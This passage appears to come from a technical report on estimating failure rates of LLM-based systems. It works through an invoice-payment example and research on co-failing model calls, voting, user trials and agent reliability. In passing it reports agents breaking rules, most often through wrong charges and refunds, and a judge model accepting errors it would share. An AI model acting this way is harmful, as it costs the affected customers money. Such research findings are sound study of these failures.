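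Her preferred remedy is to analyse how the parts control one another and ask when an ordinary action becomes dangerous. For the payment system, this means asking when it would be wrong to pay, hold an invoice or reuse an old account number. The company can use the answers to decide which cases to test, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

### How well component scores predict final results

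The best evidence on when a component result holds for the whole system comes from systems that search documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer. Researchers can score the search and the answer separately and check whether higher search scores come with higher answer scores.

A component's score sometimes barely predicts how well the whole system performs. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) studied *recall*, the share of the necessary documents that the search finds. A small model answered 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The model could see only about 160 tokens of text (roughly 120 words), so a program had to choose which snippets to pass on. Recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Adding whether the selected text contained the right answer raised this to 25.7%.

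Even when the search had found every necessary document, the selected text lacked the answer 27% of the time. In those cases the model gave exactly the right answer 11% of the time, compared with 50% when the text contained the answer. Some of the 27% did contain the answer, but in a paraphrase that the matching program didn't recognise, and a limit of 160 tokens is unusually tight. Still, the search could have passed a recall test while the model received text without the answer. A better criterion would score the text the model receives.

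A system can also perform well when one of its components scores poorly. *ANN Search* (2026) varied the recall of a fast, approximate search (the share of the closest matches it finds) from 40% to 100% and found that answer quality hardly changed on HotpotQA and two other datasets. The passages that replace the missing matches may often be nearly as useful. A company that insisted on 95% recall would therefore be paying for an improvement its users might not notice.

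Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, show that the strength of the link depends on the design of the system. They combined 15 search set-ups with four ways of generating reports and measured how many of the required facts each report covered. On a set of 19 complex report requests, the results included these two extremes:

| | Simple system: one search, then a report | Iterative system: searches again to fill gaps |
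| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between search score and facts covered | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Facts covered with the weakest search | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Facts covered with one of the better searches | 61.1% | 54.6% |

The search score measured how widely the retrieved documents covered the required facts, with less credit for repeats. The iterative system can respond to a poor result by searching again with different words, so its outputs change its later inputs. This weakens the link and may help the system recover from a bad search. The contrast makes sense, but with only 15 set-ups the correlations are imprecise (the 95% interval for 0.29 runs from about −0.26 to 0.70).

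The choice of score also mattered. In three of the four systems, a standard score that counted relevant documents had almost no correlation with how many facts the report for an individual request covered. Scores based on coverage did better, correlating at 0.16 to 0.56. Correlations this size are useful for choosing a search method but far too weak to predict whether a single report will be adequate.

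Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict an error's effect on a system's final answer from measurements of each part. They studied systems in which several language-model agents pass messages to one another, and ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, such as a false fact. Another model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From these scores, the researchers estimated how strongly earlier errors change what each agent receives and how strongly that changes what it writes. They multiplied these estimates along the chain to predict the change in the final answer. For example, if one agent passes on 50% of an error and the next passes on 60% of what it receives, 30% of the error reaches the end.

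The tests of REPA covered three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. REPA's ranking of conditions by how far errors would spread had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that predicted the final change directly from the inserted error. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25–0.26. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49.

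The study also shows that an error's effect depends on where it enters the system. The average accuracy of the final answers fell by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same false information, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent did.

REPA could help a company decide which connections to test first. It can't supply the formula's miss rate because its scores, like QUIVER's, measure how much an output changes. Yu and colleagues state that the scores aren't failure probabilities. The scoring model is also a weak point, since its judgments matched those of stronger models well on factual errors but less well on hallucinations. The researchers note that this comparison doesn't validate the earlier scores behind their main predictions.

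None of these studies gives a general rule for converting a component score into a system failure rate. The invoice company is in a better position than most because its system has few parts and the company can measure the miss rate directly.

### Inserting known errors

To measure the miss rate, the tester takes invoices whose correct values the company already knows, replaces those values with errors of the kind the new model makes, and runs the invoices through the check. Every altered invoice that the check approves is a miss. This test doesn't require new labels or running the model.

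Inserting a hundred errors would be enough to test the check in the model-swap case. At an error rate of 0.45%, the check must miss no more than 20% of the errors. If it misses 13 or fewer of the hundred, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 20%. A check with a true miss rate of 10% would pass this test 88% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 40% would almost never pass.

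Choosing realistic errors is harder. A model with an error rate of 0.45% makes only about nine errors in 2,000 invoices, too few to show the full range. The tester can find more by running the model on several years of archived scans and comparing its readings with what the company finally paid. If it misreads 3% of scans, 2,000 scans would provide about 60 real errors. The tester can copy these error patterns onto other invoices, but should use each pattern only on the kinds of invoice where it occurs. A thousand copies of the same three mistakes would give a precise result for those three mistakes only.

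By recording misses separately for amounts and account numbers, the company can also check whether it is safe to count the two together. To test the rest of the system, the company can feed it correct readings and count the wrong payments that still occur. Five years of archived invoices would provide 30,000 readings. If three led to wrong payments, the upper 95% bound on b would be about 0.026%, which would lower p\* from 0.9% to about 0.74%.

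### A limited end-to-end test

Inserted errors can't reveal problems that nobody thought of, so the company should also run some invoices through the whole system. It could replay one month's e-mails in their original order, with the bank connection switched off and the supplier records updating as they would in real use. The order matters because a stored mistake affects only the invoices that come after it. The tester should also add the unusual cases from the hazard analysis, such as a supplier who has changed banks and sends an illegible invoice, and score them separately.

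Replaying a month of 500 invoices without a wrong payment would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails on less than 0.6% of invoices, six times the target. The replay is useful for finding larger faults. A mismatch between two parts that affected 1% of invoices would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once. But the replay could easily miss the model-swap problem. At a failure rate of 0.19%, a month has a 39% chance of passing without a wrong payment, so the replay can't replace the inserted errors.

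The company could instead skip the conditions and test the whole system directly against T. This is the more convincing method, since it doesn't depend on a separate miss rate or on assumptions about how the parts interact, but it takes many more invoices. Suppose the model really misreads 0.3% of invoices, the check misses 10% of the errors and b is known to be 0.01%, so that the system fails on 0.04%. To have about an 80% chance of passing, the company would need roughly the following:

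| Test | Size | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted errors | 4,000 altered readings | The check misses at most 12% of errors |
| Model alone | 2,100 labelled invoices | The model misreads at most 0.75% |
| One-month replay | 500 invoices | No large fault in how the parts fit together |
| Full end-to-end test | 11,800 invoices | The system fails on at most 0.1% |

The claim about the system relies on the limits for both the model and the check, so each limit needs 97.5% confidence for the two together to give 95%. Not counting the altered readings, which need no new labels, the first three tests use about 2,600 invoices. The full test would need more than four times as many, almost two years' worth.

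For systems that write free text, running the whole system can be expensive even for small samples. Samuel and colleagues note that researchers must judge each new set of generated answers, but can reuse their judgments of documents to score another search method. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) recommend separate datasets for individual parts alongside tests of the whole system. They compare these datasets to unit tests, which programmers write to check single functions, because both help find which part caused a failure.

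Testing the parts also saves work later. If the company replaces the model, it can keep its evidence about the payment code as long as nobody has changed that code or the way the model's output reaches it. The company would have to repeat a full end-to-end test from the first invoice.

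## Systems with several model calls

So far, the invoice system has made one model call per invoice. Suppose the company replaces the program that splits e-mails with a second model call, and considers a third call to check the reader's output. The splitter and the reader form a chain, because both have to succeed. The reader and the checker are redundant, because a mistake gets through only if both fail.

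If the calls fail independently, so that one call's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails, an engineer can multiply their probabilities:

- In a chain, P(all succeed) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).
- With redundancy, P(all fail) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ.

If two calls each fail on 10% of demands, and their failures are independent, a chain that needs both to succeed fails 19% of the time, and a redundant pair that needs only one to succeed fails 1% of the time.

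### What co-failure does to each result

Two calls *co-fail* when they fail on the same demand. Suppose the two calls still fail 10% of the time each, but whenever either of them fails, there is a 90% chance that both do. If both fail on a share x of demands, at least one fails on 0.2 − x, so

x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x), which gives x ≈ 9.5%

| | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both calls fail | 1% | 9.5% |
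| Both calls succeed | 81% | 89.5% |

Redundancy now helps very little, since a single call would fail 10% of the time. The backup's failure rate and the chain's success rate are both 8.5 percentage points higher than the product rule predicts, because when failures fall on the same demands, more demands have no failures at all. As long as failures are positively correlated, multiplying therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of a backup.

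For a chain, the company can avoid the assumption by testing the reader on documents that the splitter produced and split correctly. The chain's success rate is then exactly the splitter's success rate times the reader's success rate on those documents. This shortcut doesn't work for redundancy, where the system's reliability depends on how often the second call fails when the first has failed.

Calls can co-fail even if neither influences the other, simply because some inputs are harder. Take a reader that misreads 0.2% of clean invoices and 6% of scans, with scans making up 10% of the total. Its failure rate is 0.78%, so the product rule predicts that two such readers will both fail on 0.006% of invoices. But even if their failures are independent on any given kind of invoice, both fail on

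0.9 × 0.002² + 0.1 × 0.06² ≈ 0.036%

This is six times the prediction, and the two readers don't share any particular blind spot. They only find scans harder than PDFs.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers first met this problem with programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

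Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked without communicating, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was admitted. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A follow-up study traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in difficult geometric calculations.

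Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would explain why changing the programming language didn't prevent them.

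Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131, about a third as many. More than two thirds of the 17,296 possible groups didn't fail at all. But if the failures had been independent, as the product rule assumes, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs, a reduction of several hundredfold.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortfall on a broader set of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average probability of solving a problem completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered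 much more than the programming language or prompt style.

### Two agents and 18,000 missions

These studies concern programs that models wrote. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) provide the most direct evidence about models that do the work themselves. They had one agent hand its work to another on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scored every answer, so no judge model could add errors. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before generating any results.

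The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. The second ran the same model on 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor on another 6,000, and a model from Google on the rest:

| Second agent | Failure rates (first, second) | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4%, 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
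| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3%, 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9%, 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

The overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. When both agents were instances of the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those.

In a handoff, the second agent may fail only because the first gave it bad input. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't separate this effect from that of shared weaknesses, but they also ran smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's work. Two instances of Mistral Small still had an overlap of about 84%, so most of the co-failure can't have come from the handoff.

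Changing the model reduced the dependence between the agents' failures in all three arrangements tested, but much of it remained. Even with Google's model as the second agent, both agents failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that dependence would fall in two steps, first with a different model and then with a different vendor, but they report that the second drop did not occur. In the table, the overlap is even higher for the different vendor than for the same vendor. This is probably misleading, because the same-vendor model, Ministral 8B, is weaker and often fails alone, which lowers the overlap. They therefore also used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed with the odds when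 it hasn't. It was about 784 for the same model, 131 for the same vendor and 107 for the different vendor, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. They disclose that they chose to emphasise this measure after seeing the data. Only one model represented each kind of vendor, so there is also too little evidence to guide purchasing.

The size of the effect is uncertain. All three are independent researchers, and the same people wrote both the agents' rules and the code that scored the agents. The replacement models differed in ability as well as origin. Pan and colleagues cite the co-failure result as a reason not to multiply component reliabilities, but they didn't repeat the experiment. The programming studies provide better corroboration, because other teams using other tasks also found that failures coincide, most of all within one model.

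The main agents also failed on more than a third of missions, while the invoice reader must fail on fewer than one in a hundred. An additional run with Grok 4.5 as the first agent comes closer to that rate. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions (1.7%) and the second agent on 113 (5.9%). The overlap was only 29%, but the second agent failed on all 33 missions that Grok failed, compared with about two expected if the failures were independent. Since this was a handoff, Grok's errors may have caused some of those failures. The run still shows that dependence can be very strong even when the overlap is modest, if one call fails much more often than the other.

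### Whether better models make different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different developers tend to fail in similar ways as they improve. They compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

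More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. Having the same developer also raised agreement, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. This conflicts with the null result for vendors, but Kim and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they compared far more models. The effect of sharing a developer is still small compared with the agreement between any two good models.

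Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen, so it is weaker evidence that models' errors would be correlated when reading an invoice, where the right answer is on the page.

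A check that compares two outputs misses an error when both outputs give the same wrong answer. If two readers return different wrong amounts, the system flags the mismatch, but if both return the subtotal, it pays that amount. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model judges another. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given that answer itself.

### Bounds that don't assume independence

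An engineer who knows only the separate failure rates can still say something about the system. Whatever the dependence, the probability that a chain fails lies between the highest single failure rate and the sum of all of them:

max(p₁, …, pₘ) ≤ P(chain fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

The upper limit is reached when no two parts ever fail on the same demand. The two limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and tightening them requires more information.

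The guaranteed success rate falls to zero once the parts' failure rates add up to 100%, as with four parts that each fail 25% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the bound "right and useless" for this reason. That is fair for agents like theirs, but the bound is useful for a chain of reliable parts. For ten calls that each fail on 0.1% of demands, the bound on the failure rate is 1.0%, close to the 0.996% given by the product rule. A company with such a chain should add the failure rates rather than try to establish whether the failures are independent.

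For redundant parts, the corresponding bound guarantees only that they all fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails. Testing two redundant calls separately therefore can't establish that the second one adds anything.

To do better, someone has to measure how the parts fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a method for cases where nobody has run the complete system, which they demonstrated on four instances of one model and 717 missions:

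1. They measured how often each agent succeeded and how often each pair succeeded together, which gave ten figures.
2. They put a confidence interval around each figure, wide enough for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence.
3. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 different patterns. A linear program searched every way of assigning probabilities to these patterns that fitted the intervals, and found the one in which all four agents succeeded least often.

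This gave a guaranteed success rate of 24.55%. Adding how often each group of three succeeded together raised it to 41.16%, because fewer assignments still fitted the data. The method assumes missions are independent of one another but assumes nothing about the agents. The calculation doubles in size with each added part, so the method suits systems with perhaps eight parts or fewer.

In this demonstration, all four agents worked on the same missions, and they all succeeded together on 53.28% of them. An ordinary confidence bound on that count would be about 50%, well above 41.16%. If a company can run all the parts on the same demands, it should count the joint results directly and keep the linear program for parts it could test only in smaller groups.

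Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence is riskier. In simulations where the true dependence differed from the fitted model in a way that couldn't be detected by comparing agents in pairs, a supposed 95% lower bound was correct in 72 of 200 runs with 250 missions each. With 2,000 missions each, it was correct in 2 of 200, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

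### Long chains

Even small failure rates add up over many steps. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a process would need a failure rate of about one in 20 million per step.

The error rate may also rise as the task proceeds if one model call or session handles many steps, because everything the model has written becomes part of its input. If it gets a value wrong early on, it treats that value as given in later steps and may build on it. The growing input is also a problem in itself. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that models become less reliable as their context grows. They also observed that a confused model tended to keep analysing and get further from the answer.

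If every step has to be right, the first error spoils the result, so further errors don't matter. They matter when a later step is supposed to catch the first error, or when separate jobs share a session. If the company had the reader process a day's invoices in one conversation, a mistake on the third invoice could affect the fortieth, and a failure rate measured in fresh sessions would no longer apply.

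Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that avoids long contexts. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, MAKER made every move correctly.

Each move was a separate task. The model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each task until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair it.

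If a single response is wrong with probability p, and wrong responses always give the same wrong answer (the worst case), a vote with a required lead of k picks the wrong answer with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At a failure rate of one in 1,000, roughly the rate measured for short responses, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to one in a million per move, which gives only about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of three reduces the error rate to one in a billion and raises the chance of success to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical in very long processes.

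The formula requires repeated responses to fail independently, even though they all come from one model. Errors on this puzzle were nearly independent. When the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it got none of them wrong both times. But a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious responses helped keep errors independent. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and when the system kept them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

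MAKER needs a task already divided into small steps, where each step needs only a little information and the system can tell whether two answers are the same. Above all, the right answer has to be the model's most likely answer at *every* step. The researchers gave the model the strategy, so the experiment tested execution and not planning. They also acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle. One complete run on one very uniform task is good evidence that the method can work, but weak evidence about how many business processes would suit it.

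Reading invoices meets the last condition only in part. Voting corrects occasional errors but reinforces an error the model makes most of the time. Suppose the model misreads a slightly blurred digit 10% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three cuts that to about 0.14%. But if the model misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 in 60% of calls, the same vote returns the wrong digit 77% of the time.

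### A second model call as the invoice check

Suppose the company wants to drop the purchase-order check and have a second call read each invoice instead, without seeing the first reading. The system pays if the two readings match and otherwise holds the invoice. The target is still 0.1% wrong payments, with 0.01% from other causes. If both calls have the same failure rate and, in the worst case, always make the same mistake when they co-fail, the threshold depends almost entirely on the overlap:

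| Overlap | First call's errors that the second repeats | Threshold for each call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 46% | 0.20% |
| 60% | 75% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.095% |
| No check at all | n/a | 0.09% |

A manager who assumed that the calls' errors were independent would accept a reader that misreads 3% of invoices. At an overlap of 30%, the system would make wrong payments on about 1.4% of invoices, 14 times the target. At 90%, the second call would double the bill and add almost no protection against wrong payments.

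The true thresholds would be somewhat higher, because two calls can misread the same invoice in different ways. If only half of the shared failures were identical, the threshold at 90% overlap would be 0.19%. Two calls are unlikely to produce the same wrong account number, but they could easily both pick the total before freight. Multiple-choice results like those of Kim and colleagues can't show what share of these failures would be identical, so the company has to measure it on invoices.

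A better plan is to keep the purchase-order check and add the second call before it. The two checks use different evidence, since the second call reads the same smudged page as the first call, while the purchase order comes from the company's own records. If the second call repeats half of the reader's errors and the purchase-order check misses 10% of them, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 5%, which would double the reader's threshold from 0.9% to 1.8%.

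That multiplication again assumes independence, this time between the checks. The errors that both calls make may well be plausible ones, such as an amount without freight, which also fall within the purchase-order check's tolerance. If that check misses 18% of the errors that both calls make, the combined miss rate is 9% and the threshold is only 1.0%. Without measuring the checks together, the company can claim only that the combined miss rate is no higher than the 10% it had before.

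The company can measure the combined miss rate the same way it would measure the purchase-order check's miss rate, by running a representative set of the reader's real errors through both checks. If none of 60 errors gets past both, the 95% upper bound is 4.9% and the threshold rises to just over 1.8%. If three get through, the best estimate is still 5%, but the upper bound is 12.4%, and the company would need more examples to relax the threshold at all.

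The company also has to count the invoices that the second call holds by mistake. Whenever the reader is right and the second call is wrong, a correct invoice goes to the clerks, who can handle only 5% of all invoices. A different model is the most promising choice for the second call, since changing the prompt did much less in the programming experiments. But a weak model would fill the clerks' queue. The company would also have to repeat the joint measurement whenever it replaced either model.

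## Where component tests fall short: users, agents and attackers

The invoice reader is easy to test because invoices arrive complete, the model's answer to one doesn't affect the next, and most suppliers aren't trying to deceive the model. Systems that talk with people, act on their own or face attackers lack at least one of these advantages. Measuring their failure rate on separate test inputs can still be useful, but it doesn't show whether the whole system meets its target.

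### A medical assistant and its users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised, preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem as if it were their own, such as a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant.

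The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups that used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. Doctors provided the reference labels. Three wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the plausible conditions.

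The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, without a user. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of these runs, but much of that knowledge never reached the people who used them:

| Relevant condition named | By the model alone | By the model in a conversation | In the user's final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
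| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

Users sometimes left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added more later. Users also lost information when they had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists of conditions were only slightly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described similar symptoms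 of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap for conditions may be somewhat exaggerated because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This gave a model that named many conditions an advantage over users, who named 1.33 on average. The gap for actions doesn't have this problem, but it was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Command R+. The models date from 2024, and the researchers added the runs without users after preregistering the trial. A newer model might ask better questions, but it would have to be tested with users to find out.

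Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but across the ten scenarios their scores for conditions were unrelated to real people's, and their scores for actions were only weakly related.

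A system like this needs a test with real users from its intended audience, scored on their final decisions. Replaying recorded messages isn't enough, because what a user writes next depends on the model's last reply.

### Reviewers who trust the model too much

The trial measured people both as part of the system and as a baseline. The three groups with a model show how often a person and a model together go wrong, while the control group shows how well people do without one. If a health service needed nine in ten patients to choose the right action, it could reject all three assistants without looking at the control group.

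A clerk who reviews the invoice reader's output is also part of the system. The clerk's miss rate replaces *a* in the formula for p\*, and the company has to measure it even if it never measures how accurately clerks read invoices on their own.

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output because the reviewer trusts the system too much. It makes the reviewer's miss rate easy to underestimate. Suppose a clerk has to approve every reading before payment, in place of the purchase-order check. In a trial where the clerk reads each invoice before seeing the model's answer, 10% of the model's errors get through, which gives the same 0.9% threshold as before. In daily work, the clerk sees the model's answer from the start and it is nearly always right, so the clerk begins to approve invoices at a glance. If 30% of errors now get through, the threshold falls to 0.3%.

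A better model could make the clerk less careful. At 24 invoices per working day, a clerk using a model with a 0.9% failure rate sees an error about once a week. At 0.1%, the clerk sees one about every two months, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

Pan and colleagues describe how such an error can pass through a system. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though no single part seems to have failed. Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and other doctors did worse with an AI system's help than the system did alone. Those doctors may have rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice, so the studies aren't clear evidence of over-reliance.

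The company can measure the clerk's miss rate by slipping known errors into the clerk's ordinary queue and, before payment, removing any that the clerk misses. The clerk should know that this happens, but not when. If the clerk misses at most 11 of 60 inserted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 30%. The company should spread the 60 errors over a year, because inserting them all in one month would make the clerk unusually watchful. Even then, at a failure rate of 1%, they would double the number of errors the clerk sees, so the measured miss rate may still be slightly too low.

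### The case for testing people and models together

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) want what they call "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly, to become standard. They argue that such tests are more realistic, can measure helpfulness and interpretability directly, and would steer developers towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

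Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, citing research by Bansal and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues found that maximizing a model's accuracy on its own can make the team of person and model less useful, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong. A company that chose its model by component failure rate alone could therefore end up with a worse system.

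They don't want to abandon standalone tests, and propose three tiers:

1. Test the model alone, as a quick and cheap screen.
2. Use simulated people while developing the way that people and the model work together.
3. Test with real participants before deployment.

What to measure depends on the person's role. If the model recommends and a person decides, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how well the person judges when to overrule it. If the model decides and a person supervises, they would measure the share of errors the supervisor catches and whether the supervisor stays attentive. For the invoice clerk, the share of errors caught is one minus the miss rate.

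The main objections to testing with real people are cost and noise. Recruitment is slow, and participants differ in skill, including skill at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing infrastructure and reserving the largest studies for systems close to deployment. Their second tier, which uses simulated people, looks weaker in light of the medical trial. They accept that simulated people lack much of the fatigue and bias of real ones, and recommend them only for screening. But if a simulation's scores are unrelated to real users' results, it could screen out the wrong designs.

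They propose starting with software engineering, where people alone, AI alone and two forms of collaboration would work on the same real problems. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people, AI and the two together on programming problems. Its user logs and surveys suggest that the best participants used the AI to find better approaches as well as to carry out work they had already planned.

Much of this debate is about the direction AI research should take, which a company doesn't need to decide. If a person's decision determines whether a company's system fails, the company has to test the person and the model together, whatever it thinks about automation.

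### Agents that choose their own steps

An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools, such as a search engine or a payment program. Suppose the company replaces the invoice reader with an agent that looks up suppliers, writes to them about unclear invoices, keeps notes and schedules payments. Its failure rate is harder to define, for several reasons:

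- **Memory.** The agent's notes about one invoice can affect later ones, so a hundred invoices are no longer a hundred separate trials.
- **Tools.** The agent can send an e-mail or make a payment that nobody can take back. To repeat a test fairly, the company has to restore everything that the first attempt changed.
- **Self-chosen steps.** An agent that writes to suppliers has to deal with their replies, while one that never writes doesn't receive any. The operational profile therefore depends partly on the model that the company is testing.

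Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to agents. The definition requires a clear criterion for failure, a known operational profile and fixed operating conditions. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing. The company can specify all three requirements for the invoice reader, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it.

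As with a long session, the company can treat an agent's whole task as one trial. It starts each trial from a restored copy of the environment, scores the final state, and checks whether the agent did anything forbidden along the way. Lasting memory makes the trials much longer. If the agent keeps its notes for a month, each trial has to cover a month of work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of months contain a serious failure, the company would need 59 simulated months without one, or about 29,500 invoices. It would be easier to clear the notes after each invoice.

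### Four dimensions, twelve metrics and 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 others with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. They scored the results with twelve metrics:

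| Dimension | What the metrics compare or measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Success or failure across repeated runs; types of action; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats or tool interfaces change; when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration); whether it is higher for successes than failures (discrimination); a score that combines the two |
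| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs but failed it on others. They tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

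Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, though the tests covered only a few such changes. Many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed, an ability that matters in any system that sends doubtful cases to a person. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

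The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score. They leave safety out because an average could hide rare but serious harm. They acknowledge that this makes the score incomplete and that the choice of metrics and weights is subjective. For example, consistency helps an agent that handles refunds but hinders one that suggests ideas. They answer the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway by pointing out that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, a level current agents haven't reached on realistic tasks.

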